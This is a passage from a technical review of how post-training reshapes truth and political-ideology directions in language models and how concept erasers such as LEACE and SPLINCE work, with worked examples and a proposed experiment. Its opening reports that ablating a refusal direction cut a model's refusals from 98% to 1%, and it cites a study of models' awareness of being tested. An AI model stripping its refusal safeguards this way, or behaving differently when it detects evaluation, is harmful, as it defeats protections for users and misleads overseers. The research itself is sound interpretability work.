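The direction for refusing harmful requests changed much more. Ablating the refusal direction found in the instruction-tuned model reduced that model's refusals from 98% to 1%, while ablating the direction found in the base model reduced them only to 95%. Post-training can therefore preserve one concept's direction and change another's in the same model. If it preserved the truth direction but rotated the ideology direction, the angle between them could change.

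Post-training can also change how different kinds of truth relate to one another. Ying and colleagues tested whether probes trained on ordinary truth could detect sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but after post-training it was 0.59 in the smaller model and 0.62 in the larger one. The cosines between these probes and probes trained on sycophantic lies also fell. Results for Qwen models were similar. A truth direction that is stable on facts about cities may therefore still relate differently to other concepts after post-training.

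Overlap between truth and another concept can also disappear, as it did for occupational status in OLMo-2 32B. Nobody appears to have tested whether the same happens with ideology.

### Partisanship before and after instruction tuning

Post-training can change political answers considerably. According to *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), Falcon 3 gave the conservative answer to 37% of policy questions before instruction tuning and 20% afterwards.

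Tam looked for the internal changes behind such shifts by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Tam gave both models the 84 prompts described earlier and projected their layer-18 activations onto the partisan direction, where positive scores are Republican.

| | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
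| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Different features active across all prompts | 706 | 244 |

The generated text also changed after instruction tuning. The base model's highest score came from the prompt "The Heritage Foundation promotes...", which it completed in the voice of that conservative think tank. The instruction-tuned model described the foundation from the outside and listed its positions. The base model took different sides on different prompts, calling Medicare for All a disaster for the American people and Donald Trump's presidency a disaster for the environment.

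Tam also checked the five features with recognisable political content, such as attacks on the Biden administration. They were occasionally active in the base model but inactive on all 84 prompts in the instruction-tuned one. Tam concludes that post-training leaves partisan structure in place but disconnects it from the model's output.

However, Tam fitted the partisan direction to the instruction-tuned model and then used it for both models. Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores therefore can't be read as partisan positions, although its text often matched those scores. Some of the base model's wider spread may come from variation unrelated to politics. The sparse autoencoder also appears to be the one Tam trained on the instruction-tuned model for the earlier study, so its count of active features in the base model may partly reflect how poorly it fits that model.

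The prompt format may also have narrowed the scores. The instruction-tuned model's outputs read like chat replies, while the base model's continue the unfinished sentence. If Tam used a chat format for only the instruction-tuned model and took the activation at the last token, that token would have been the same formatting marker for every prompt, which would probably make the activations more alike. Tam doesn't describe the format, so this is only a possibility. Giving both models identical text would rule it out.

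Tam originally identified the inactive features from the tweets that activated them most, apparently in the instruction-tuned model, so that model can still represent an attack on Biden when it reads one. The 84 prompts show only that these features aren't active when the model is about to respond to a neutral opening.

### Can the instruction-tuned model still be steered?

Tam tested the disconnection by steering both models along individual features on 12 prompts. With the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the instruction-tuned model still gave a balanced description. The partisan scores shifted by the same amount in both models, which Tam takes as evidence that the internal representation still responds to steering. But adding a fixed vector always changes the score by the same amount, so only the difference in text is evidence of a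 disconnection.

Tam's earlier steering experiments seem to contradict this result, because steering along the full partisan direction often reversed the same instruction-tuned model's stance. One explanation is that steering with a single feature moves the model much less along that direction. At the highest strength in the later study, the anti-Biden feature shifted the partisan score by 1.46, compared with 12 for the full direction. In the earlier experiments, the model also continued the prompts like ordinary text, so it may not have been in its usual role as an assistant.

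The later study included the full direction as a control, but Tam reports only how far it moved the scores, not how it affected the text. If the instruction-tuned model's text stayed balanced with that control too, the prompt format would be the more likely explanation. If the text became partisan, post-training has weakened but not removed the connection between partisanship and output.

We couldn't infer how partisanship relates to truth even from a complete disconnection. The spread of scores fell by 70%, but reducing the variation along a direction doesn't change that direction's angle to another.

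### How to measure the angle across a model family

No study appears to have measured the angle between the truth and ideology directions in even one model, let alone across model sizes or training checkpoints. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison for a single concept, a model's awareness that it is being tested. In OLMo models, the cosine between the base model's direction and the post-trained models' directions was 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. The directions after three kinds of post-training were almost identical to one another, with cosines of at least 0.998.

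A cosine of 0.72 corresponds to a rotation of about 44°. If the truth and ideology directions began at right angles and only the ideology direction rotated that far, the cosine between them could stay at 0 or become as large as 0.69, depending on which way the ideology direction turned. Measuring each direction's stability separately therefore gives only an upper bound on how much the angle between them changed.

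OLMo 2 would be a good model family for a direct test because it ranges from 1 to 32 billion parameters and its developers have released checkpoints from pre-training and post-training. Researchers could measure the angle between the truth and ideology directions within each model, then compare the angles across models. They can't compare the directions themselves across model sizes, because each model has its own activation space.

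To test the effects of scale and post-training, researchers would fit the truth direction to plain and negated factual statements, and the ideology direction to opposing policy opinions, using the same statements at every model size and checkpoint. The text should have no instructions or chat formatting. Poulis and colleagues found that differently worded instructions all changed the truth direction in much the same way, so if only the post-trained models were given an instruction, its effect could be mistaken for an effect of post-training.

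Researchers should also compare layers at the same relative depth and report results for every layer, since truth directions can stabilize at different depths. They should choose the token carefully too, because the full stop may not always be the best one. Marks and Tegmark found that in the largest Llama 2 model, the full stop carried information about the truth of statements about cities but not of Spanish translations.

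Noise could make the truth and ideology directions appear more aligned in larger models even if the true angle between them is the same. Suppose the true cosine between the mean differences for truth and ideology is 0.5, and researchers estimate each difference from 100 statements per class, with noise of standard deviation 1 in each of 100 dimensions. The noise adds a random vector with a squared length of about 2 to each estimate. If both true differences have length 1, the measured cosine will be about 0.17. If both have length 3, as they might in a larger model, it will be about 0.41.

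Researchers can correct for this by estimating each direction twice, from separate sets of statements. If t₁ and t₂ are the two truth estimates and i₁ and i₂ are the two ideology estimates, the corrected cosine is

cos(t₁, i₁) / √(cos(t₁, t₂) × cos(i₁, i₂))

In the example, the two estimates of each direction have a cosine of about 0.33 in the smaller model and 0.82 in the larger one, so the correction gives 0.5 for both. The correction becomes unreliable when the two estimates barely agree. Such weak agreement is likely early in pre-training, since the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues memorised facts before it separated true from false.

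At each size and checkpoint, researchers would also record the AUROC for each concept, the whitened cosine on new statements, and the model's lean on political questions, with the answer order reversed half the time. A shuffled-label baseline for each model would show how much overlap to expect by chance. With only four sizes, the corrected cosine would rise at every step by chance 1 time in 24, so a steady increase would be weak evidence unless the changes were large compared with the measurement error.

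The checkpoints would help locate the source of any overlap. If the corrected cosine were already 0.3 at the end of pre-training and stayed there, fine-tuning couldn't have created the overlap. If it rose from 0 to 0.3 during the first stage of fine-tuning, the data used at that stage would be the first thing to examine. If the model's answers moved left while the cosine stayed at 0, the political shift would have happened without the truth and ideology directions moving closer together.

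## How does LEACE erase a concept?

The relation between truth and ideology matters most to someone who wants to remove one and keep the other. A common tool for this is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a formula published by Belrose et al. (2023). It changes activations as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from recovering a label from them.

### When is a concept linearly erased?

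A probe can give the same prediction for every statement, whatever the activation. If 60% of the statements in a dataset lean left, the best constant prediction is a 60% chance of leaning left. Activations are linearly guarded if no linear probe can do better than the best constant prediction. Belrose and colleagues proved that this is true exactly when every class has the same average activation.

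The same condition can be written as a covariance. Let z be 1 for left-leaning statements and 0 for right-leaning ones, and let p be the share that lean left. Then

Cov(x, z) = p(1 − p)(m_L − m_R)

where m_L and m_R are the average activations of the two sides. The covariance is zero exactly when the averages are equal.

When both classes have the same average activation, no linear probe can do better than a constant guess on the usual measures of error. A linear probe gives each activation x the score w·x + b, so its average score is also the same for both classes. The usual error measures are convex, which means that the average error over a set of scores is never smaller than the error at their average. Replacing every score with its class average therefore can't increase the error, and because the two averages are equal, it turns the probe into a constant guess.

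Conversely, suppose the averages m_L and m_R differ. Adding a small weight along m_L − m_R to the best constant guess makes the probe score left-leaning statements slightly higher on average than right-leaning ones. If the weight is small enough, this reduces the error, so a linear probe can do better than the best constant guess.

The guarantee covers convex errors, but not AUROC or accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that some linear scores can still rank the classes after erasure. Suppose every right-leaning statement scores 0, while three quarters of the left-leaning ones score 1 and the rest score −3. Both sides average 0, but the AUROC is 0.75. A probe trained in the usual way on the same statements wouldn't find this score, because its error is lowest when it gives every statement the same score.

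### The formula

Many linear maps make the averages equal. The crudest replaces every activation with zeros. LEACE is the one with the smallest average squared change:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the average activation, μ. It then multiplies by W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This step, called whitening, makes the activations' coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. P keeps only the part that lies along the covariance between the whitened activations and the label. W⁺ then reverses the whitening, except in directions where the activations never varied. The result is the part of the activation that carries linear information about the label, which the formula subtracts from x.

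With two classes, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ × w·(x − μ) / (w·δ)

where δ is the mean difference and w = Σ⁻¹δ gives the weights of a least-squares probe. LEACE thus uses the probe to measure how far to move each activation, and then moves it along the mean difference.

With more than two classes, P keeps several directions, at most one fewer than the number of classes. LEACE also works with continuous labels such as DW-NOMINATE scores, but its guarantee then covers only squared error.

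### A worked example

Suppose each activation has two numbers, with covariance matrix Σ = diag(4, 1). Half of the statements are labeled 1 and half −1, and the covariance between activation and label is (0.5, 0.5). With these labels, the mean difference δ is twice that covariance, so δ = (1, 1).

The whitening matrix is W = diag(0.5, 1), which turns the label covariance into (0.25, 0.5). That vector points along (1, 2), so the matrix P that projects onto it has rows (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8). Reversing the whitening gives W⁺PW, with rows (0.2, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.8). Subtracting W⁺PW from the identity matrix gives the erasing matrix, with rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.2, 0.2). The erasing matrix turns the label covariance into (0, 0), because 0.8×0.5 − 0.8×0.5 = 0 and −0.2×0.5 + 0.2×0.5 = 0.

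If x₁ and x₂ are the two numbers after centring, LEACE subtracts 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ from both. The average squared change is 2 × (0.2²×4 + 0.8²×1) = 1.6.

A simpler method, mean projection, ablates the mean difference. It subtracts 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ from both numbers, for an average squared change of 2 × (0.5²×4 + 0.5²×1) = 2.5. It makes the class averages equal too, so it erases the label just as completely. LEACE makes a smaller change because it relies less on the first number, whose variation is mostly unrelated to the label. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary ablation is the same as LEACE when activations have a mean of zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Activations in real models are far from meeting these conditions.

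### Why ablating a probe's weights is not enough

The least-squares probe in this example has weights proportional to (1, 4). Ablating that direction gives every statement the same score on the old probe. But the mean difference becomes (1, 1) − (5/17)(1, 4), or about (0.71, −0.18), so a new probe can still predict the label. The table compares the methods, assuming that each class is normally distributed.

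| Method | Activations move along | Mean difference left | Average squared change | AUROC of a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.83 |
| Ablating probe weights | (1, 4) | (0.71, −0.18) | 1.18 | 0.61 |
| Mean projection | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| LEACE | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The cosine between the probe's weights and the mean difference is 0.86 here, so ablating the weights' direction leaves about half of the mean difference's length. If the two were nearly perpendicular, almost all of that length would remain.

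*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* describes a similar result from a 2023 test on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The data were pairs of sentences in which one describes a more pleasant event than the other. Logistic regression was the most accurate method tested, at about 83%, but its weights had a low cosine similarity with every other method's direction. After the researchers ablated the direction of those weights, a new probe did as well as if they had erased nothing. Mean projection worked about as well as LEACE.

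Ablating probe weights can also remove much, but not all, of a signal. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) ablated the weights of a probe that detects memorised text at one layer of a small Pythia model. The signal at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, where 0 means no signal. Tam's partisan direction also came from a logistic regression, so ablating it probably left some linear partisan signal.

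Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) fits a probe, ablates its weights, and repeats with a new probe until no probe works. This removes more dimensions than necessary. When Belrose and colleagues used INLP to erase parts of speech from BERT, an older language model, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions and a probe could still beat the majority guess. LEACE removed 17. The two methods also led to different conclusions about BERT, because erasing parts of speech harmed its word predictions most at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE. Some of the harm from INLP probably had nothing to do with parts of speech, since it removed hundreds of dimensions.

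EleutherAI, which developed LEACE, proves in its post *diff in means* that for a label with two classes, any linear probe that beats a constant guess must have weights less than 90° from the difference between the two class means. Once that difference is zero, no linear probe can beat a constant guess.

### Erasing at every layer

Erasing a concept at one layer doesn't stop later layers from computing it again. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to remove parts of speech from one layer of BERT, then trained new probes on the layers after it. When the information was removed from any of the first seven layers, the later probes lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. BERT could probably recompute the part of speech from the word itself. When the word was hidden and the information was removed from the second layer, later probes reached only 33–42%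 accuracy. Similarly, a model could recompute a speaker's party from the speaker's name after party is erased at an earlier layer.

Belrose and colleagues therefore proposed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit an eraser to the first layer's activations, erase the concept there, and run the edited activations through the next layer. They then fit a new eraser to that layer's output and repeat the process through the last layer. They fit the erasers in sequence because each erasure changes the activations that later layers produce, so erasers all fitted on the unmodified model may not work.

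"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" (2023) removed part-of-speech information from LLaMA and Pythia models and measured how well the models still predicted text. The table gives the error in bits per byte for four of the seven models, where lower is better. The "random directions" column is a control that removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) extends mean projection to several classes. The last column is a baseline that predicts each token from its overall frequency.

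| Model | Unmodified | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

LEACE did less damage than SAL in every model, so its smaller change matters in practice. Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. That is plausible, but it can't explain all of the damage. In three of the four Pythia models, predictions after LEACE were worse than the token-frequency baseline, and a model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use token frequencies. The random control doesn't rule out general damage, because activations vary little along random directions.

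Scrubbing can also make activations grow. In the worked example, LEACE turns (1, −1) into the longer vector (1.6, −0.4). Over many layers, this growth sometimes became so large that the model produced no valid output. The researchers fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection, using just enough of the projection to keep the total variance from rising. The blend still guards the label because both of its parts do.

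Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts than parts of speech, which would also check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Political ideology would be a suitable concept to test.

### What can survive erasure?

LEACE equalises each label's average activations over a whole dataset, so the label can remain readable within parts of it. Belrose and colleagues also erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession, with accuracy falling only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. They compared how often the classifier was right about women and men in the same profession, and the typical gap between the two rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158, even though no linear probe could recover gender across the whole dataset.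 One likely reason is that women and men within a profession still had different average activations.

The same could happen with political topics. Suppose a model represents economic positions along one axis and social positions along another, with equal variance and no correlation between them. Left and right differ by (1, 0) on economic statements and by (0, 1) on social ones. If half the statements are economic and half are social, the overall mean difference is (0.5, 0.5), and LEACE erases the direction (1, 1). The difference becomes (0.5, −0.5) on economic statements and (−0.5, 0.5) on social ones. These cancel out, so no linear probe trained on all the statements can tell left from right, although a probe trained only on economic statements still can.

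He and colleagues measured such leakage in an image model's internal representations of chest X-rays. They erased information about whether a patient had a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat a collapsed lung. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a linear probe that also received the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.82 before erasure.

After LEACE, nonlinear probes can recover much more of a concept than linear probes can. Suppose half of the left-leaning statements lie at −1 along some axis, the other half lie at 1, and all the right-leaning statements lie at 0. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but a probe that uses the distance from 0 separates them perfectly.

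*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tested for this in 13 language models, with sycophancy, gender and the safety of responses as the concepts. After LEACE, a small neural network still predicted the concept more accurately than always guessing the majority class, by 18 to 19 percentage points on average. It was at chance in only 5 of the 39 combinations of model and concept. For sycophancy, however, linear methods erased nearly all the information.

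Their own method repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and adjusts the activations to reduce what the probe can detect, while keeping them close to naturally occurring activations. Applied after LEACE, it reduced the average advantage to 1.5 points or less. This result is empirical and covers one kind of probe, so it doesn't guarantee protection against others. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) seeks a guarantee by learning a representation that is statistically independent of the concept but preserves the rest of the activation. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging other information, unless it uses detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

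Linear erasure is the relevant kind for keeping a linear truth probe from using partisan signal. Nonlinear traces of that signal matter more if the aim is to stop the model itself from using it, because the layers after the erasure are nonlinear.

Even the linear guarantee is exact only on the data used to fit the eraser. He et al. erased attributes from four image models' representations of faces. Linear probes had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 (chance) on the images used for fitting, but between 0.538 and 0.554 on new ones. Probes trained on fresh examples after LEACE also did better than chance in the test on pleasant sentences.

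This happens because the estimated mean difference is never exactly right. He et al. show that the squared length of the difference left after erasure, measured in whitened space, grows with d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions and are normally distributed, and LEACE is fitted to 10,000 independent statements from each side. A probe with unlimited new data could then use the remaining difference to reach an AUROC of about 0.74. With 100,000 statements from each side, it could reach about 0.58. A probe with less data would do worse. These figures also assume that the new statements are of the same kind, so an eraser fitted to tweets could leave more partisan signal in essays.

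LEACE erases whatever the labels capture, which only approximates the intended concept, as Elazar and colleagues caution about erasure in general. With party labels on tweets, LEACE would erase some of the formal style that Tam found in the partisan direction, and would leave in any political difference that doesn't divide the parties on average. Labelling the statements by both topic and side would remove more of the political signal, but it would also erase more directions, some of which might help to separate true statements from false ones.

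## Can partisan signal be removed without harming factual discrimination?

LEACE removes a partisan label by erasing the component of activations along one direction, the difference between the mean activations for left-leaning and right-leaning statements. This also erases any part of the truth signal that lies along that direction. For linear truth probes, this loss has an exact formula, so researchers can predict it in advance by measuring the overlap between truth and ideology.

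### The cost for a linear truth probe

A common measure of a least-squares probe is its explained variance, the share of the variance in the labels that its scores account for. It is 0 for a probe that does no better than a constant guess and 1 for a perfect one. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) gives it as gᵀΣ⁺g / Var(y), where y is the label, g is the covariance between the activations and the label, and Σ⁺ is the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, ignoring directions in which the activations never vary.

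Whitening simplifies this by turning the covariance matrix into the identity. Let t and p be the whitened covariances with the truth label and the partisan label. If the truth label has a variance of 1, the truth probe's explained variance is |t|², the squared length of t. LEACE removes the component along p from every whitened activation, so t loses that component too. If c is the cosine between t and p, the lost component has length c|t|, and by Pythagoras' theorem the new squared length is

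|t|² − c²|t|² = (1 − c²)|t|²

Erasing the partisan label therefore multiplies the explained variance by 1 − c², where c is the whitened cosine between the two least-squares probes. The table starts from an explained variance of 0.80. The AUROC column assumes equal numbers of true and false statements and normally distributed scores.

| Whitened cosine c | Explained variance after erasure | AUROC of a new truth probe |
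|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.997 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.990 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.926 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.725 |

A strong probe can lose a good deal of explained variance before it misranks many statements.

Erasing more labels does more harm to factual discrimination. If researchers erase economic and social ideology separately, and the two whitened covariances are at right angles to each other and have cosines of 0.3 and 0.4 with t, the factor is 1 − 0.09 − 0.16 = 0.75.

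The eraser can also be fitted on one kind of text, such as policy opinions, and the truth probe on another, such as facts about cities. A probe trained on the erased activations is equivalent to a probe on the original activations whose weights are orthogonal to the eraser's mean difference. The factor is therefore still 1 − c², if c compares that mean difference with the truth covariance and uses the covariance matrix of the factual statements.

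### Erasers fitted to skewed data

The value of c depends on the statements as well as on the model. In the toy model that stores truth and ideology at right angles, the truth and ideology labels have a correlation of 0.4 if 70% of left-leaning claims and 30% of right-leaning ones are true. If both labels are perfectly readable, c is also 0.4, and erasing ideology removes 16% of the explained variance even though the concepts don't overlap in the model. If the shares were 90% and 10%, the correlation would be 0.8 and the loss 64%. With equal shares, there would be no loss.

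Skewed data can also make the eraser politically biased. Suppose the truth axis runs from −1 (false) to 1 (true) and the ideology axis from −1 (right) to 1 (left), and that left-leaning claims in the data average 0.8 higher on the truth axis than right-leaning ones. LEACE closes that gap by subtracting 0.4 from the truth position of every left-leaning claim and adding 0.4 to that of every right-leaning one. A true left-leaning claim then ends up at 0.6 and a true right-leaning one at 1.4.

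This happens because LEACE makes the average representations of left- and right-leaning claims equal, even though the left-leaning claims in this dataset were true more often. On a balanced set of claims, a truth probe would now score right-leaning claims higher. Training a new probe wouldn't help, because the representations no longer vary along the ideology axis, so the probe can't use it to undo the shift. Erasing ideology to remove a truth detector's left-wing bias could therefore introduce a right-wing bias.

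### Keeping the truth signal on purpose

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces an eraser called SPLINCE. Like LEACE, it removes the covariance between the activations and one label, but it also keeps their covariance with a second label unchanged. Here, the first label would be partisan side and the second would be truth.

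In whitened space, LEACE moves each activation parallel to p onto the plane perpendicular to p, where its component along p is zero. SPLINCE also moves activations parallel to p, but onto a different plane that contains t. Both methods reduce p to zero, and SPLINCE leaves t unchanged because t lies on that second plane.

Removing p while preserving t is impossible if the two lie along the same line, because no linear map can send a vector to zero and also leave it unchanged. With several partisan labels, it is impossible whenever t lies in the subspace spanned by their covariances. When t is close to that line or subspace, SPLINCE exists but becomes unstable. The part of t perpendicular to p has √(1 − c²) of the original length, and SPLINCE has to stretch it to compensate, by a factor of 2.3 at c = 0.9 and 7.1 at c = 0.99. It stretches any noise in that direction by the same factor.

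The next table shows the results of applying both methods to the toy model, with each eraser fitted to the 70% and 30% data. Each pair gives the position on the truth axis, then the ideology axis.

| Claim | Before | After LEACE | After SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, left-leaning | (1, 1) | (0.6, 0) | (0.71, 0.29) |
| True, right-leaning | (1, −1) | (1.4, 0) | (1.67, 0.67) |
| False, left-leaning | (−1, 1) | (−1.4, 0) | (−1.67, −0.67) |
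| False, right-leaning | (−1, −1) | (−0.6, 0) | (−0.71, −0.29) |

The truth positions after SPLINCE are those after LEACE divided by 0.84, which is 1 − c². A new probe trained after LEACE can make up for this difference with larger weights, so it would gain nothing from SPLINCE. The same is true in any number of dimensions. Both erasers collapse the same line to a point, so a new linear probe can apply the same sets of weights to the original activations after either one, and the best set gives the same predictions. The exception is a regularised probe, which benefits from the stronger signal after SPLINCE because regularisation penalises large weights.

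The later layers of a running model have fixed weights, so they cannot be refit after erasure. For a layer that reads the truth axis directly, the average gap between true and false claims in the fitting data is 2 before erasure, 1.68 after LEACE and 2 after SPLINCE. SPLINCE preserves the average gap for every fixed linear read-out. A layer that responded only to claims above 0.65 on the truth axis would miss true left-leaning claims after LEACE but not after SPLINCE.

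However, SPLINCE also preserves correlations that come only from the dataset. In the last column of the table, true claims are on the left of the ideology axis whichever side they favour, because most true claims in the fitting data were left-leaning. A layer that uses this axis would process true claims as left-wing. SPLINCE therefore still needs balanced data. In the toy model, if the claims are balanced, both methods set ideology to zero and leave truth unchanged.

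### Tests on other labels

Pont and Garth compared these methods on four datasets by erasing one label and training a new classifier to predict another. In biographies, for instance, they erased gender and predicted profession. They report worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the combination of the two labels where it does worst. For political claims, one such combination would be true claims that the right welcomes.

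| Method | Bird photographs | Biographies | Tweets | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 56.5% | 78.8% | 39.2% | 53.3% |
| LEACE | 13.7% | 59.5% | 50.5% | 52.6% |
| SPLINCE | 13.7% | 59.0% | 50.5% | 52.6% |
| Disentangling, then LEACE | 74.5% | 81.6% | 58.0% | 60.6% |

LEACE and SPLINCE gave the same result on three datasets and nearly the same on the fourth, as expected for newly trained classifiers from the argument above. The loss on bird photographs was large because the labels are strongly correlated, with most water birds in that dataset shown against water and most land birds against land. On tweets, erasure helped the worst group, probably because the classifier could no longer use the erased label as a shortcut.

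The last row uses Pont and Garth's method, which transforms the activations before erasure to reduce interference between the two concepts. They define interference as the fraction of one concept's readability that disappears when LEACE erases the other. For least-squares probes and single labels, this fraction is c². They prove that no reversible linear transformation can change this fraction, so the method has to discard information or transform the activations nonlinearly. That may be harmless for a classifier trained afterwards on stored activations, as in these tests, but the later layers of a language model might be unable to use the result.

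Erasing a label can do very little harm when the label is unrelated to the information someone wants to keep. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to erase the source or language of documents from the embeddings of ten models. These embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector, tend to group texts by where they came from, so senators' tweets about immigration are closer to tweets about taxes than to bills about immigration. With one multilingual model, a search for the French version of a German court summary returned the right document first 18% of the time before erasure and 75% afterwards.

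They then applied two of these erasers to unrelated benchmarks for legal and news document search and sentence similarity. Average scores didn't fall, which is encouraging for political erasure. But the benchmarks measure matching by subject, and "Toronto is in Canada" has the same subject as "Toronto is in Japan", so an eraser could destroy the truth signal without lowering these scores. Language is also an unusually prominent label, probably more prominent than partisan slant, and the gains from erasure were largest where a single direction accounted for much of the variation in the embeddings (a correlation of 0.79).

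### The limits of perfect erasure

LEACE blocks only linear probes. To block every possible probe, an eraser has to make the activations statistically independent of the partisan label, and any method that does this also loses some useful information.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the limit in bits. Let X be the original activation, A the label and Z the erased activation. If Z contains no information about A, then

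I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The left side is the information Z keeps about X. The right side is the information someone who already knows A still needs to identify X.

Suppose there are eight equally likely activations, one for each of four left-leaning and four right-leaning claims. Identifying one of them takes 3 bits, or 2 bits if its political side is known. A perfect eraser can keep those 2 bits by pairing each left-leaning claim with a different right-leaning one and giving both the same activation.

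How much information about truth survives depends on whether the paired claims are both true or both false. Suppose there are four left-leaning and four right-leaning claims. If two on each side are true, the eraser can pair true with true and false with false, and no information about truth is lost. If three left-leaning claims are true but only one right-leaning claim is, at least two pairs must combine a true claim with a false one. The best truth probe can then classify only 75% of the claims correctly.

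A similar limit applies to larger datasets. After perfect erasure, a truth probe must classify the same share of each side's claims as true. Suppose the two sides have equal numbers of claims, and 70% of left-leaning and 30% of right-leaning claims are true. If the probe classifies a share q of each side's claims as true, it is wrong on at least |0.7 − q| of the left-leaning claims and |0.3 − q| of the right-leaning ones, so its average error is at least 20%.

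LEACE avoids this limit in the toy model. After erasure, true claims still have positive truth positions and false ones negative, so a probe can classify every claim correctly. However, partisan information remains. The probe classifies 70% of left-leaning claims and 30% of right-leaning claims as true, so its classifications help predict a claim's political leaning.

An eraser can also be designed to leave some information about the label. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* cites a result that keeping u bits about X means revealing at least u − H(X | A) bits about the label. In the example with eight claims, keeping 2.5 of the 3 bits would reveal at least half a bit about the side. The paper assumes that no activation occurs under both labels. This is reasonable for opposing policy statements but not for party labels on tweets, since a Democrat and a Republican can post the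 same sentence.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measured how much task accuracy is lost as an unwanted label is gradually erased from a model's activations. In each round, their method, Obliviator, trains a small network to reduce the statistical dependence, including nonlinear dependence, between the activations and the unwanted label. It then rearranges the result to make the remaining useful information easier to read. After every round, they recorded the accuracy of a task classifier and of the best of several nonlinear probes for the unwanted label.

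Obliviator was tested on erasing gender from BERT's activations for biographies and race from its activations for tweets. After the best earlier methods, a nonlinear probe could still predict the erased attribute 8 to 14 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the most common label. Obliviator brought the probe close to that baseline. It usually preserved more task information when given the task labels, which SPLINCE requires. For removing partisan signal, the task labels would be truth labels.

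Erasure did less damage in more capable models. On the biographies, activations from Llama 3.2 1B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model kept more information about profession than those from BERT or GPT-2. When Obliviator had the profession labels, the DeepSeek model lost only a little accuracy even at full erasure. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a real-world link between gender and profession. But that can't be the whole explanation if women and men in the dataset hold some professions at different rates, because perfect erasure then lowers the best possible accuracy for every model. A better model can only get closer to that limit. The models also differ in age, training and number of dimensions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

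They also varied how skewed the data was. In one version, African-American English made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones. The more skewed the data, the more sentiment information was lost when race was erased. An eraser fitted to political claims should have the same problem if one side's claims are true much more often than the other's.

### A decisive test

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have applied LEACE to party or ideology and then measured factual accuracy. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) instead erased information about whether a prompt was political and measured refusals. Tam came close by ablating the partisan direction, but didn't score the output for accuracy.

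A direct test needs three sets of statements: opposing policy opinions to fit the eraser, plain and negated facts to train the truth probes, and the balanced political claims for testing. The opinions should be purely normative. If they included factual claims, one side's claims could be true more often, and the eraser could then remove truth signal along with partisan signal.

AlDahoul and Zaki show how to assemble and use the political claims. They took statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated clearly true or clearly false, and excluded ones that began with "Says". After an exploratory study, they settled on their predictions before testing them on 400 new claims. PolitiFact's ratings would also work for an erasure test, but fact-checkers choose which claims to check, so researchers would still have to balance truth and partisan side within each topic.

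Researchers should then measure how much partisan signal is left in statements they did not use to fit the eraser. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) compared five ways of finding a concept's subspace in text and speech models. LEACE did well at removing a concept without affecting others, but it worked less well on unseen data. With 4,096 dimensions, even the 13,855 pairs in TwinViews-13k are probably too few for complete erasure on new statements. Researchers should train both linear probes and small neural networks to detect partisan side, within each topic as well as across topics, because probes can sometimes still detect side within a topic after LEACE.

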